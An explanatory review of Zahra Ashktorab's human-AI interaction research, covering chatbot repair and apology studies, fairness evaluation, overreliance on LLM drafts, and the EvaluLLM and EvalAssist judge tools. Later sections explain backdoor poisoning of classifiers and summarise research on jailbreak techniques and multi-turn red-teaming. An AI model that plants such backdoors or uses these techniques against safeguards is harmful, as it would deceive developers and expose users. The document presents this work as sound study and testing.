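# Zahra Ashktorab on human-AI interaction, red-teaming and LLM-as-judge evaluation

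## Who is Zahra Ashktorab, and what did the earlier research find?

Zahra Ashktorab is a researcher at IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, New York. She works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers to suit them. Much of her work concerns how people and AI systems interact when the system makes a mistake. Her recent papers mostly deal with large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to a prompt. Several concern LLM-as-a-judge, the use of a language model to grade or compare the outputs of language models, and she is a co-author of two tools for this, EvaluLLM and EvalAssist. A related subject is red-teaming, deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. Her dblp publication list, which runs to November 2025, contains no study of how people red-team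 language models.

Ashktorab earned her doctorate in human-computer interaction at the University of Maryland in 2017 and then joined IBM's Thomas J. Watson research center. She has co-authored nearly all her publications, and her frequent collaborators at IBM include Casey Dugan, Werner Geyer, Qian Pan, James Johnson and Michael Desmond. O'Reilly's *Zahra Ashktorab* (2019), a speaker biography for a technology conference, mentions a mix of quantitative and qualitative methods. The IBM chatbot studies combine the two by counting which option people choose and then sorting the reasons they give.

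### Designing against cyberbullying with teenagers

In her doctoral thesis, *Designing Cyberbullying Prevention and Mitigation Tools* (2017), Ashktorab argued that strictly algorithmic approaches cannot solve cyberbullying, because the behaviour is complex and each social media platform enables it in different ways. She put more weight on helping people after an attack.

The thesis starts with ASKfm, a question-and-answer site where people can post semi-anonymously. *Beyond Cyberbullying*, a 2017 paper by Ashktorab, Eben Haber, Jennifer Golbeck and Jessica Vitak, found that the site enabled bullying, but that its users also disclosed sensitive things about themselves and received support from others. Anonymity helped with both, so removing it to stop the abuse would probably remove some of the support as well. Two further studies explored a gentler intervention, which was to send anonymous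 positive messages in response to bullying. Ashktorab first examined whether users would welcome these messages, which she named "Cyberbully Reversal Pings", and then sent them to ASKfm users who had received abuse.

For another part of the thesis, she used participatory design, which involves a technology's future users in designing it, whereas older methods ask them to react to existing designs. In *Designing Cyberbullying Mitigation and Prevention Solutions through Participatory Design With Teenagers*, Ashktorab and Vitak (2016) worked with fourteen ninth graders (aged 14 and 15) and seven twelfth graders (aged 17 and 18) at a private American high school. Five of the 21 pupils had experienced cyberbullying. Each group met the researchers five times over five weeks, usually for about 45 minutes.

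The first session was a focus group about social media habits. In the second, the pupils discussed invented cases, such as a Facebook page mocking a new girl's clothes, and thought about what might help. They kept proposing tools that already existed, so in the third session the researchers handed out markers, stickers and pipe cleaners and asked for prototypes of anything at all. The fourth session combined ideas across groups. In the fifth, the pupils criticised their own designs, and the researchers prompted them to consider whether each would work in real life, was usable and was ethical.

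This produced nine designs, several of which controlled content. SMILE let users list their own "buzzwords" and then accept or reject any post that contained one. "Watch Yo Profanity" blocked swear words, and "Hate Page Prevention" used face detection to find accounts that reposted someone's photos to mock them. "Exclusion Prevention" warned users who were about to crop a friend out of a picture. "Reporting Bullies With Feedback" told users what happened to their complaints, and "The Broiler" insulted people who insulted others. The other three designs offered comfort to victims. The "Happy App" connected victims with one another, "Fight Back" added a chat room with trained therapists, and the "Positivity Generator" replaced nasty posts with uplifting quotations from a celebrity (the pupils chose Kanye West).

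Ashktorab and Vitak report no vote on the nine designs, so we don't know which one the teenagers liked best, but they do report the teenagers' criticisms. The teenagers rejected The Broiler because they thought it was wrong to bully the bullies. They doubted that a filter could tell an insult from affectionate swearing between friends, and wanted the recipient to make the final decision, since the recipient knows who sent the message. Someone asked what would happen if a friend looked bad in a photo and wanted to be cropped out. The teenagers agreed that all the invented cases were cyberbullying except one, in which a girl kept disappearing from her friends' Instagram pictures. They argued heatedly about that case.

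Ashktorab and Vitak drew a theme they named "Designing for Support" from the three comfort designs. They argued that earlier design work had concentrated on the bully. The theme is a reasonable addition to that work, although it rests on 21 pupils at one school, most of whom said that cyberbullying was not much of a problem there. Nobody had yet built or tested the prototypes. The last study in the thesis went further by following real users of a mitigation system over time, which showed them positive posts and images from their own past to remind them of the support they had.

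In SMILE, a person writes down the standard, software applies it, and the person reviews the result. The much later work on language model judges has the same structure.

### When a chatbot misunderstands

At IBM, Ashktorab turned to studying the failures of machines. Chatbots of the late 2010s typically sorted each message into one of a fixed set of "intents", such as a greeting or a request for a new credit card, and gave each intent a confidence score. If every score fell below some threshold, the chatbot had probably not understood the message. *Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared eight things the chatbot could do next.

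| Strategy | What the chatbot does after a likely misunderstanding |
|---|---|
| Top response | Acts on its best guess and gives no sign of trouble |
| Repeat | Signals that it did not understand and repeats its opening prompt |
| Confirmation | Asks whether its best guess is right |
| Options | Lists likely requests to click on, plus "none of the above" |
| Defer | Passes the user to a human agent |
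| Keyword highlight explanation | Responds, and highlights the words in the user's message that led to the guess |
| Keyword confirmation explanation | Names the words behind its guess and asks whether the guess is right |
| Out-of-vocabulary explanation | Points out the words it did not understand, so that the user can rephrase |

The scenario had banking, shopping and travel versions. In the banking version, a customer asks to add a daughter to a credit card, and the chatbot mistakes this for a request to add a new card. The customer's second attempt worked in half of the conversations and failed in the other half. Three settings, eight strategies and two outcomes made 48 scripted conversations. Participants watched two of them side by side, with the same setting and outcome, then picked the chatbot they preferred and explained why.

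The participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Of the 340 participants, 137 failed the attention checks, which left 203 people and 1,624 comparisons. Ashktorab and colleagues ranked the strategies with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for pairwise choices. They fitted a score for each strategy to the choices people made, with the chance of A being chosen over B equal to A's score divided by the sum of the two scores.

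Participants preferred the options strategy to each of the other seven. They said it was quick, saved typing and made the chatbot seem more intelligent. The out-of-vocabulary explanation came second. The order of the rest is much less certain, and the evidence that participants preferred options to the out-of-vocabulary explanation is slightly weaker than it looks. The researchers divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by eight to allow for multiple tests, but eight strategies make 28 pairs. Dividing by 28 gives a threshold of about 0.0018, and the p-value for the comparison between the top two strategies (the probability of so large a gap if people had no real preference) was 0.002. The results for options against the other six strategies would easily meet the stricter threshold.

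People's preferences also depended on how the conversation ended. Handing over to a human agent ranked last when the second attempt succeeded, but second when it failed. Repeating the prompt was far more acceptable when the second attempt succeeded. The setting made no detectable difference. A chatbot that uses one strategy for every breakdown will therefore frustrate some users, and a sensible design might offer options first and a human if those fail.

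Linguists have found that people talking to each other generally prefer to correct themselves rather than have the listener do it, perhaps partly because nobody likes to be at fault. In this experiment, however, people preferred the chatbot to do the repairing. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that blame stops mattering when the listener is a machine, and that clicking once takes less effort than writing a new sentence. Either explanation could be true, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. A smaller experiment, *Troubleshooting Conversations* (2024), compared requests to rephrase, polite wording and suggestions of what the user might have meant, and also found a positive effect for suggestions.

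### When a chatbot apologises

A chatbot built on an LLM usually gives a fluent answer even when it has misunderstood the question, so the user has to notice the mistake. When the user objects, the chatbot usually apologises. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, tested which kind of apology people prefer. The team included IBM researchers as well as philosophers and a psychologist at the University at Albany, and they registered their analysis plan before collecting the data.

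They started from the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full, or "categorical", apology, which include an accurate account of the facts, acceptance of responsibility, a commitment to reform and appropriate emotion. Real apologies have only some of these. A rote apology is little more than "I'm sorry". An explanatory apology adds an account of how the mistake happened, and an empathic one focuses on the harm to the other person.

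Participants read three conversations between a chatbot and Alice, a fictional user. In the bias case, Alice says she likes problem solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would have said the same to a boy. In the fabrication case (often called hallucination), the chatbot gives her a reference to an article that does not exist. In the factual case, the chatbot gets the time of a reservation wrong because of a time zone. Participants then saw two apologies and chose one. The same correction followed whichever apology they chose. Each person judged all three pairs of apologies in all three cases, plus one attention check.

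The researchers recruited 195 people through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and kept 162 after setting aside a pilot group of 20 and removing 13 for failed checks or poor answers. Across 1,326 comparisons the explanatory apology came first, the empathic second and the rote last, and every gap was statistically significant. The separate cases look less tidy:

| Case | Ranking | Which gaps were significant |
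|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Bias | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others; explanatory over rote was not |
| Fabrication | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

The bias case is the clear exception. Its explanatory apology attributed the error to stereotypes in the training data, which some participants took as an excuse. Others found the empathic apology too placating, and some did not think Alice was owed an apology. Of the comments on the bias error, 40% described it as minor and 19% as major.

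Participants may well have had a preference between explanatory and rote apologies for the fabrication that 162 people were too few to establish. The comparison gave a p-value of 0.040, which would have passed an ordinary test and failed only after the correction for multiple comparisons. Ashktorab and colleagues propose that people have no settled expectations here because they rarely meet someone who invents a source and then cheerfully apologises for it. That is plausible, but only a guess. The invented article did damage trust. Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the time-zone mistake than after either the fabrication or the bias.

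Personality had some effect on which apology people preferred. People who enjoy chatting with chatbots tended to prefer empathic apologies, and people with a strong wish to understand and control the system tended to prefer explanations. More surprisingly, people who thought chatbots had less of a mind were more likely to choose empathy. In their written reasons, about half of those who chose an explanation said they appreciated having one, but among those who rejected it, the most common complaint was that it gave needless information, and the next was that it made excuses. Brevity was by far the most popular reason for choosing the rote apology. The experiment had no "no apology" condition, so we don't know whether some people would have been happiest with just the corrected answer.

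Each kind of error also appeared in only one story, and each apology had only one wording. A mistaken dinner reservation and sexist career advice differ in their stakes as well as in the type of error. The explanatory apology for bias repeated the stereotype ("a woman would be interested in teaching"), and a few participants found the apology itself sexist. A differently worded explanation might have done better. On this evidence, I would not adopt a rule that biased outputs call for empathy and factual errors call for explanations.

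Both chatbot studies are limited by their method, since participants read a scripted conversation and imagined themselves in it. They had no real task, such as adding a daughter to a card or finishing a paper, and the researchers had decided in advance whether the repair would work. This allowed a clean comparison, because the versions differed only in the strategy or the apology. But the results are preferences and provide little evidence about performance. A list of options helps only if it includes the right one, and how often that happens depends on the chatbot. In the apology study, Alice always ended up satisfied, so the study didn't test whether an apology brings a disappointed user back the next day.

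The samples also limit how widely the findings apply. People who do online tasks for pay are used to following instructions from strangers and have reason to finish quickly, which may be why 40% of the 2019 participants failed the attention checks. Those who remained were 69% male and mostly college-educated, and 88% were native English speakers. Because scenarios were assigned at random, comparisons within such a group are still fair, but bank customers, or people in countries with other habits of politeness, might choose differently.

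### Playing with an AI partner

Games get around part of this because players have to act and researchers can count how often they win. In *Human-AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Ashktorab, Liao and colleagues (2020) had 164 Mechanical Turk workers play a cooperative word association game in which each side had only part of the information. Some players believed their partner was a person, and others believed it was an AI. The researchers also varied the level of confidence players saw. They measured players' rapport with the partner, how intelligent, creative and likeable the partner seemed, the share of games won and the number of turns needed.

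Players who believed they had a human partner rated that partner higher on all four social measures and described it in more positive words. Win rate and turns to completion showed no difference, though a small effect could have gone unnoticed in a sample of 164. This matters for anyone who evaluates AI by asking people for their impressions. If a belief about the partner can change a rating of intelligence without changing the game results, the rating partly measures that belief.

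The result also may not hold in every game. In a word game, both players want the same thing. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains in any single round by betraying the other but both do better over time if they cooperate. In their laboratory experiment, 126 people played against an AI (GPT-5.2) and could chat with it either before every round or only at the start of each series of rounds. Cooperation began at about the same level as among 108 people in an earlier experiment with human partners. The human pairs then reached almost complete cooperation, while the people facing the AI levelled off below that. The partners really were different, so belief alone cannot explain the gap, but it suggests that people can behave differently with AI and human partners when there is something to gain from distrust.

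In the other game study, *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) examined how players thought their AI partner worked. A mental model here is the rough understanding of a system that people form as they use it. The study used the game Passcode, in which one player gives one-word hints and the other guesses the secret word. Katy Ilonka Gero of Columbia University led the work, and Ashktorab was the second author.

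To know which beliefs were wrong, Gero and colleagues first had to establish how their hint-giver, WordBot, behaved. Its design was a poor guide to this, because its database of common knowledge included a good deal about Paris, yet its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". The researchers analysed many of its hints and found that it kept no information from earlier rounds and rarely changed its hints in response to a wrong guess. It was decent on food, where 11% of its hints were bad, and weak on geography, where 35% were. About 29% of its hints were synonyms and 11% were antonyms.

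Eleven people recruited from IBM then played while thinking aloud. The antonyms confused them, and one player said so when faced with "chill" and "hectic". Some participants immediately blamed the AI for any odd hint, even when the hint made sense in retrospect. Others kept justifying plainly useless hints, which resembles overreliance, the habit of accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

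In the larger study, 89 Mechanical Turk workers played five or ten rounds as the guesser and then rated statements about how WordBot worked. Gero and colleagues split them at the median number of wins. The less successful half believed more strongly that WordBot adjusted its hints to their guesses (an average rating of 4.6, against 3.9 for the more successful half) and that it remembered previous games (4.4 against 3.6). Both beliefs were false but natural, since a human partner would do both things. The less successful half also overestimated the number of antonym hints.

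The study cannot show that a correct picture of the AI helps people win. The researchers could not assign people to win or lose, so winning may have shaped people's picture of the AI instead. They could control the number of rounds, and people who played ten rounds gave no different answers from people who played five.

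## How do people look for failures in AI systems, and what is known about red-teaming?

Practitioners, meaning the data scientists, engineers and researchers who build or test AI systems at work, can choose their own tests, whereas WordBot's players had to work out its habits from its hints. Practitioners also have to decide whether a system is good enough to release. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) studied how 24 of them made that decision.

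### Choosing a fair classifier

The system was a classifier that labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Researchers use two main definitions of fairness for such software. Group fairness means treating groups comparably, so a bank's software should approve loans for men and women at similar rates. Individual fairness means treating similar individuals similarly, so two job applicants whose CVs differ only in the name should get the same answer. A toxicity classifier can violate both. If the word "gay" appears mostly in abusive comments in the training data, the classifier may learn to treat the word as abuse and flag harmless posts that contain it.

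Participants came from four American institutions, some academic and some industrial. They imagined launching a social media platform and having to pick one of three classifiers to flag toxic comments. Model A was standard, Model B had extra training for individual fairness, and Model C had extra training for group fairness. About 90% of the comments were non-toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been about 90% accurate. Participants therefore also saw the accuracy on toxic comments, the accuracy on non-toxic comments, and the average of the two (balanced accuracy).

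Participants chose a model four times. They made the first choice after seeing overall accuracy figures, and the second after seeing accuracy figures for comments that mentioned particular minorities. Before the third choice, they saw four sentences in which one identity word changed, for example from "young" to "gay" to "black". Before the fourth, they ran ten tests of their own.

| Model | After overall accuracy | After accuracy by group | After the swapped words | After their own tests |
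|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (standard) | 21 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| B (individual fairness) | 1 | 2 | 16 | 11 |
| C (group fairness) | 2 | 12 | 1 | 4 |

At each of the first three steps, the most popular model was the one trained for whatever the screen displayed. This is worrying because Models B and C were almost identical on the study's own measures. Their balanced accuracy was 88.29% and 88.30%. Changing the identity word left Model B's verdict the same for 73.6% of comments and Model C's for 72.3%, compared with 49.7% for Model A. Model B was even slightly ahead on group fairness, the property Model C had been trained for. Yet Model C won by twelve votes to two on one screen and lost by sixteen to one on the next. The models differed too little in fairness to explain this swing, which probably came from the few groups and sentences that participants happened to see. Everyone also saw the screens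 in the same order, so earlier screens may have influenced later choices.

Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing practitioners both kinds of fairness, which would help, but practitioners can also misread a fairness figure. On comments containing "african", "african american" or "black", Model A caught 94.2% of the toxic ones but wrongly flagged 40.5% of the harmless ones. All ten people who chose Model A on the group screen gave its high accuracy on toxic comments as their reason, and some thought this protected minorities.

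The participants' own tests are the closest thing in this study to red-teaming. Some participants drew on the news or on abuse they had seen online, and others tried to trick the models with ambiguous words such as "short". But of the 97 sentence tests that participants wrote or altered, 54 kept a sentence supplied by the researchers and changed only the identity words. The rest used sentences that were either blatantly toxic or plainly harmless. Nobody tried a sentence that insults one group but would be harmless about another, for which a good classifier should give different results. Several participants found it hard to think of anything to type, and they ranked the ready-made tests above the blank ones. Examples help people get started, but they probably also narrow what people try.

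### Overreliance

People find it harder to spot a mistake when the AI has already offered an answer. The resulting overreliance is a particular problem when people label training data for other systems, because their mistakes go into that data.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues studied one version of the problem in *AI-Assisted Human Labeling* (2021), which concerned batching, where software groups similar items so that a person can label them together. *PEANUT* (2023), a paper on a tool for labelling video and sound, explains that batching speeds up the work, but a person may trust the AI's grouping and give the whole batch one label without checking each item. A single careless click can then create many wrong labels. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), which Michael Desmond led and Ashktorab co-authored, tested an assistant that predicts the most probable labels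 for each item, and reported that it made people faster and more accurate. An average gain like this can still hide cases in which the AI was wrong and the person followed it.

A later experiment by Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), looked at those cases directly. The work began because a large company wanted a chatbot to answer employees' questions about leave, insurance and travel, and needed example conversations to train it. Two people can write these together, but it is quicker for one person to ask the questions, let an LLM draft each answer from a company document, and correct the draft. If the person leaves an invented fact in the draft, the chatbot may learn it.

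Thirty-four employees each answered eight questions in this way, giving 272 answers. The LLM's draft was correct for four of the questions. For the other four it was a hallucination, defined here as an answer that sounded relevant but had no support in the document. For example, the draft answer to a question about booking hotels for personal trips was to use the corporate credit card, but the document required a personal one.

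The researchers tested three cognitive forcing functions, interface steps that make people think before accepting an answer. "Formulate" made participants write their own answer before they saw the draft. "Read First" showed them the document before the rest of the task. "Highlight" coloured the passages of the document closest in meaning to the draft. Each participant used one of these functions on half of the questions. There was reason to expect the functions to work, because an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found that steps of this kind reduced overreliance when people made decisions with AI advice.

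Four of the authors then rated the answers on six yes/no questions about faithfulness to the document, accuracy and completeness, without knowing which condition each answer came from. The average score was 5.77 when the draft was correct and 4.34 when it was a hallucination. Answers written with a forcing function were not reliably better than answers written without one (p = 0.079), and no function measurably reduced the drop in score from hallucinated drafts. This test does not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the functions improve overall quality. But with only about eleven people per function, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

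Overreliance also explains only part of the drop in quality. Raters found AI text in about 92% of the answers that started from a correct draft, but in only 13% of those that started from a hallucination. So people usually rejected the bad drafts and then had to write an answer without help. The hallucinations always came with the same four questions, which may have been harder. One was how many days of maternity leave an employee gets, and the right answer was that the agent did not know and the employee should ask a manager.

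Among the 13%, some people copied the false draft or trimmed it a little. Others pasted it in and then added the correct answer from the document, so the employee would read in one message that the corporate card was fine and that a personal card was necessary. This can't happen in decision experiments, where a person either accepts or rejects the advice. Another participant first wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the draft and repeated its claim in their own words without pressing the copy button. The button also went unused in 45 of the 142 answers containing AI text, so a company that monitored reliance by counting copies would miss about a third of it.

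Two further claims in the paper are weaker. It classes 19 of the 34 participants as people who ignored correct drafts, but if participants used 92% of the correct drafts, they ignored only about eleven in total, too few for 19 people to have ignored one each. Ashktorab and colleagues also suggest that Formulate tired people out, so they relied on the AI more when the step was absent. This idea rests on a comparison between the Formulate and Highlight groups, which were made up of different people, and the p-value was 0.09. Their proposal to add the extra step only when the AI has low confidence is reasonable but untested.

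There is some evidence from elsewhere that extra work can backfire. In an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that requiring people to correct the AI errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic factor, and those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

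How well people judge an AI's answer seems to depend heavily on whether they can check it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on questions where the AI had low confidence, people adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The employees were far better at telling right from wrong, and one plausible reason is that they had the relevant document in front of them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were factual. Showing them evidence improved their judgements where the AI was right and did not detectably worsen them where it was wrong, whereas some more leading forms of help did worsen judgements where the AI was wrong. Review processes seem likely to benefit more from making the evidence easy to inspect than from asking reviewers to think harder.

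### Planted faults and risk detectors

The failures described so far were accidents, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately. In a backdoor attack, the attacker mislabels training images that contain a chosen object. The resulting classifier does well on standard tests but misclassifies images in which the object appears. For example, it might recognise every animal correctly unless the animal is wearing a particular hat.

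*The Design and Development of a Game to Study Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021), with Ashktorab as first author, describes the Backdoor Game, which is based on this threat. Players uploaded their own photographs containing backdoor objects and saw how different poisoned classifiers reacted. The researchers interviewed eight people who had tried an early version, then released the game to 68 Mechanical Turk workers. They wanted to help security researchers learn which objects make effective backdoors, and to collect a more varied set of objects than a laboratory would think of. The game was also meant to teach, like others from the same group. O'Reilly's (2019) notice for a talk by Casey Dugan and Ashktorab described "Guess the Backdoor", in which players used a real detection technique called activation clustering to find the tampering.

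Players of these games knew that a fault existed and roughly what form it took. Because someone testing a new language model knows neither, the games provide little evidence of how well people would find such a fault unprompted. They do show why adversarial testing is necessary, since a poisoned classifier can pass every ordinary accuracy test.

Once people know which failures matter, they can train a model to detect them. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a family of IBM models for this purpose. Its 23 authors include Inkit Padhi, listed first, and Ashktorab. The models read a user's prompt or a system's response and output "Yes" or "No" for a specified risk, such as social bias, violence, sexual content or an attempt to bypass a system's safeguards. For systems that answer from retrieved documents, they also check whether the documents are relevant to the question and whether they support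 the answer. Such a check could in principle have caught the advice about the corporate card before an employee saw it.

A detector of this kind still leaves people with decisions to make. Users can set the probability at which a risk counts as present. A low threshold catches more harmful text and flags more harmless text, which is the trade-off that divided the 24 practitioners. Users can also write their own definitions of risk, but they need to test these before relying on them. The developers trained and tested the models on English data, and they warn that adversarial attacks may produce wrong or harmful outputs. In other words, someone has to red-team the detector as well. (The EvalAssist tool also uses Granite Guardian as a judge.)

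### How people red-team language models

These projects are closely related to red-teaming, but none of them examines how people do it, and no 2026 study by Ashktorab appears to either. The known findings about the practice come from other researchers.

Some red-teaming began as a hobby. Nanna Inie and colleagues studied people who try to make language models fail, and Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, reported that these people acted out of curiosity and creativity, with no interest in profit or harm. The study catalogued 35 techniques for jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce output that its safeguards are supposed to block. That range suggests that amateurs can be inventive and that a fixed test is unlikely to cover everything they might try.

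Professionals often depend on fixed tests. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, some of them at IBM, interviewed 22 practitioners for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). The participants did not agree on what red-teaming is. For some it meant using one language model to attack another. Others studied what humans do, and one team collected forum discussions to learn how ordinary users attack models by hand. Their reasons also varied, from filling technical gaps to meeting legal requirements, and some cared most about fixing the weaknesses afterwards.

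Much of the practitioners' work went into datasets of adversarial prompts that can be reused across models. These datasets determine which harms an evaluation can detect. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* concludes that practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the user. For example, a question about the dose of a medicine may be routine from a nurse and alarming from someone in distress, but the two cases look identical in a dataset that contains only the question. Participants also said that most studies use single prompts, whereas real attempts to elicit harmful output can extend over a conversation in which the user hides their goal. A model could therefore do well on such a dataset and still fail in ordinary use.

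The fairness study had a similar weakness because its participants tested isolated sentences, and the paper recommends showing the surrounding text. Participants also stayed close to the examples they had been given. Instructions may steer red-teamers in a similar way, which *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines with evidence from past exercises and controlled simulations. Readers of a red-teaming result need to know what the testers were told to find. For example, one report that paper cites describes an exercise at an academic medical centre that focused on copyright. A team with that brief has little reason to look for biased medical advice, so finding none would not be reassuring.

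Software can suggest lines of attack that people would not think of themselves, though there is still little evidence that this helps. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a tool that writes adversarial prompts from an invented person's point of view. Eleven industry practitioners worked first by hand, then with automated help based on a list of risk categories, and finally with personas they could write and edit. This is a sensible way to gather opinions about a tool, but the sessions grew more complex as they went on, so a better result in the last one could come from practice as well as from the personas.

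Another approach is to recruit testers who have first-hand knowledge of the harm. Ashktorab and colleagues had already recommended diverse teams after seeing practitioners test classifiers with words from their own experience. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim and colleagues (2026) study red-teaming by members of stigmatised groups and discuss how to make it both ethical and empowering for them. People who have suffered from a stereotype may be the quickest to recognise it in a model's output, but the job requires them to provoke that output repeatedly.

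Red-teaming can be unpleasant work. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares it with content moderation, where companies were slow to consider how daily exposure to disturbing material affects workers, and calls for research on the labour arrangements and psychological effects of red-teaming. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that simulating malicious people and soliciting harmful material can damage testers' mental health in ways specific to this job, and that employers should treat this as a workplace safety issue.

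## How do EvaluLLM and EvalAssist turn a person's standards into a language model judge?

Someone has to grade the outputs that red-teaming and fairness tests produce. Older automatic scores compare each output with a reference answer. BLEU, designed for machine translation, measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference translation, and ROUGE does something similar for summaries. These scores work badly when there are many good answers. "Vivien Leigh's dress sells at $137,000" and "Buyer pays six figures for film costume" could both be good headlines for the same article, but they have no words in common. Often there is no reference answer. People can grade without one, but they are slow and expensive, especially early in a project when the outputs keep changing.

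A language model judge can also work without a reference answer if it has a criterion, which is a written standard with a set of answer options. The hard part is turning a person's idea of a good headline into a criterion that a model applies as that person would. IBM built EvaluLLM and then EvalAssist to help with this.

### EvaluLLM and the eight interviews

EvaluLLM compares language models on a task the user chooses. The user picks a dataset, writes a prompt (such as one asking for a headline for each article) and selects the models. The user also chooses a judge and describes a good output in an empty text box. The judge compares the outputs two at a time, and EvaluLLM ranks the models by win rate, the share of comparisons each one won. In a blind review, the user picks the best output without knowing which model wrote it, and EvaluLLM reports how often the user and the judge agreed.

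The tool uses pairwise comparison, judging which of two outputs better meets a criterion. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) explain this choice by citing earlier research, which found that grading outputs one at a time can miss small differences and that the resulting scores change more when a different model does the judging.

The researchers interviewed eight data scientists and engineers at a large technology company, all of whom had evaluated language models in the past year. Each participant thought aloud while using EvaluLLM to find the best model for writing headlines for CNN and Daily Mail articles.

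Participants struggled with the empty text box because they had to describe a good headline before seeing any. One found it hard even to decide what makes a title good. Participants expected to need several rounds of revision, and people's standards tend to change as they grade more outputs, which researchers call criteria drift. The win rate also gave too little detail, because a single figure does not distinguish a headline that is accurate but dull from one that is lively but wrong.

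Participants also complained about how EvaluLLM compared models. It sent the same prompt to every model, but experienced practitioners adapt their prompts to each one. One participant imagined testing five models with 20 configurations each. Another noticed that one model's output always seemed to come first and asked whether the system switched the positions.

Pan and colleagues made nine design recommendations. Several of them reappear in EvalAssist, the later tool:

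| What participants wanted | Recommendation | EvalAssist's version |
|---|---|---|
| To see outputs while writing the criterion | Refine it on a small sample first | A table of test outputs, then export to code |
| More structure than an empty box | Editable templates | A form for the criterion and a catalogue of examples |
| To compare many prompts and settings | Support different set-ups | Accepts text from any source |
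| Quick feedback on agreement | Show the effect of each change | The expected result beside the judge's result |
| Openness about bias | Show the prompts and swap the order of answers | A warning about positional bias |

The recommendations draw on the research literature as well as the interviews, and the study did not test them. Eight people using ten examples from one dataset can reveal problems in a prototype, but not how common those problems are. Pan and colleagues also proposed an automatic check for inconsistencies in the user's judgements, which would be useful given criteria drift, but the 2025 papers on EvalAssist don't describe one.

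### Writing a criterion in EvalAssist

Two papers from 2025 describe the main tool, EvalAssist. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) focus on how the judges work, and Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues (2025) on the design. Do's *LLM-as-a-Judge* lists Ashktorab as one of three user researchers on a team that also included designers, engineers and machine learning researchers.

EvaluLLM generates the outputs it evaluates, whereas EvalAssist evaluates outputs that users paste in. Practitioners often produce outputs with elaborate systems, such as one that searches a company's documents before answering, and an evaluation tool could not easily reproduce them all. EvalAssist users also choose the judge, so they can avoid using the model that generated the outputs, since models tend to favour their own responses.

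Suppose an engineer wants to check whether summaries of news articles are faithful to the articles. (The article here, about the sale of a film costume, comes from a demonstration by Ashktorab and colleagues, but the rest of the example is hypothetical.)

1. The engineer chooses direct assessment, which means judging one output at a time against a criterion with defined options. Pairwise comparison is the other choice.
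2. The engineer pastes in the article and names it "article", so that the criterion can refer to it.
3. The engineer writes the question "Does the summary agree with the article?" and two options. "Yes" means that the summary gets the main facts right, and "No" means that it gets them wrong.
4. The engineer enters a summary to test: "A dress from Gone with the Wind sold for $137,000 in Beverly Hills on Sunday." The auction was on a Saturday, so the engineer sets the expected result to "No".
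5. The engineer picks a judge and runs the evaluation. The judge returns "Yes" and explains that the film, price and place are correct. EvalAssist shows that the two results disagree.
6. The engineer realises that "main facts" left room for small errors. In the new version, "Yes" means that the article supports every statement in the summary, and "No" means that it fails to support at least one, however minor. The judge now returns "No".
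7. After testing more summaries, including some faithful ones, the engineer exports the criterion to a notebook of Python code and applies it to the whole dataset.

When the judge disagrees with the user, the criterion may need work or the judge may be wrong. In the real demonstration, the user expected "Yes" for one summary and the judge returned "No". Its explanation was that the summary copied the first two paragraphs of the article and lacked accuracy, though copied text is unlikely to be inaccurate. Copying would not count against a summary under a faithfulness criterion, so our engineer might add that length and style do not matter. Explanations can help users find a gap like this, but users should check the explanations too.

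### The prompts behind a verdict

EvalAssist sends the judge a chain of prompts. The first asks for an open-ended assessment of the summary in light of the article and the criterion. This borrows from chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. EvalAssist then uses one prompt to condense the assessment into the explanation the user reads, and another to select a verdict based on the assessment.

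EvalAssist selects a verdict by presenting each option as the judge's answer and reading the probability that the model gives to the option's first token (a word or piece of a word). If "No" has a probability of 0.83 and "Yes" has 0.12, the verdict is "No". Desmond and colleagues explain that this takes more computation than letting the model write an answer, but the result is always one of the user's options. A model writing freely might answer "mostly". The probabilities also provide a rough measure of certainty.

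The explanation and the verdict therefore come separately from the assessment, so they could in principle disagree. Granite Guardian, the specialised risk detector, uses a single prompt instead of the chain because its developers trained it to judge.

Desmond and colleagues tested the judges on datasets that people had already labelled, and no judge was best at every task. The judges did better with simple criteria than with ones that needed more nuanced understanding. On complex criteria, they tended to score more harshly than people did, although people also agreed less with one another on these. Splitting a complicated standard into several simple criteria might therefore help, but Desmond and colleagues do not report testing that.

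### The cost of comparing pairs

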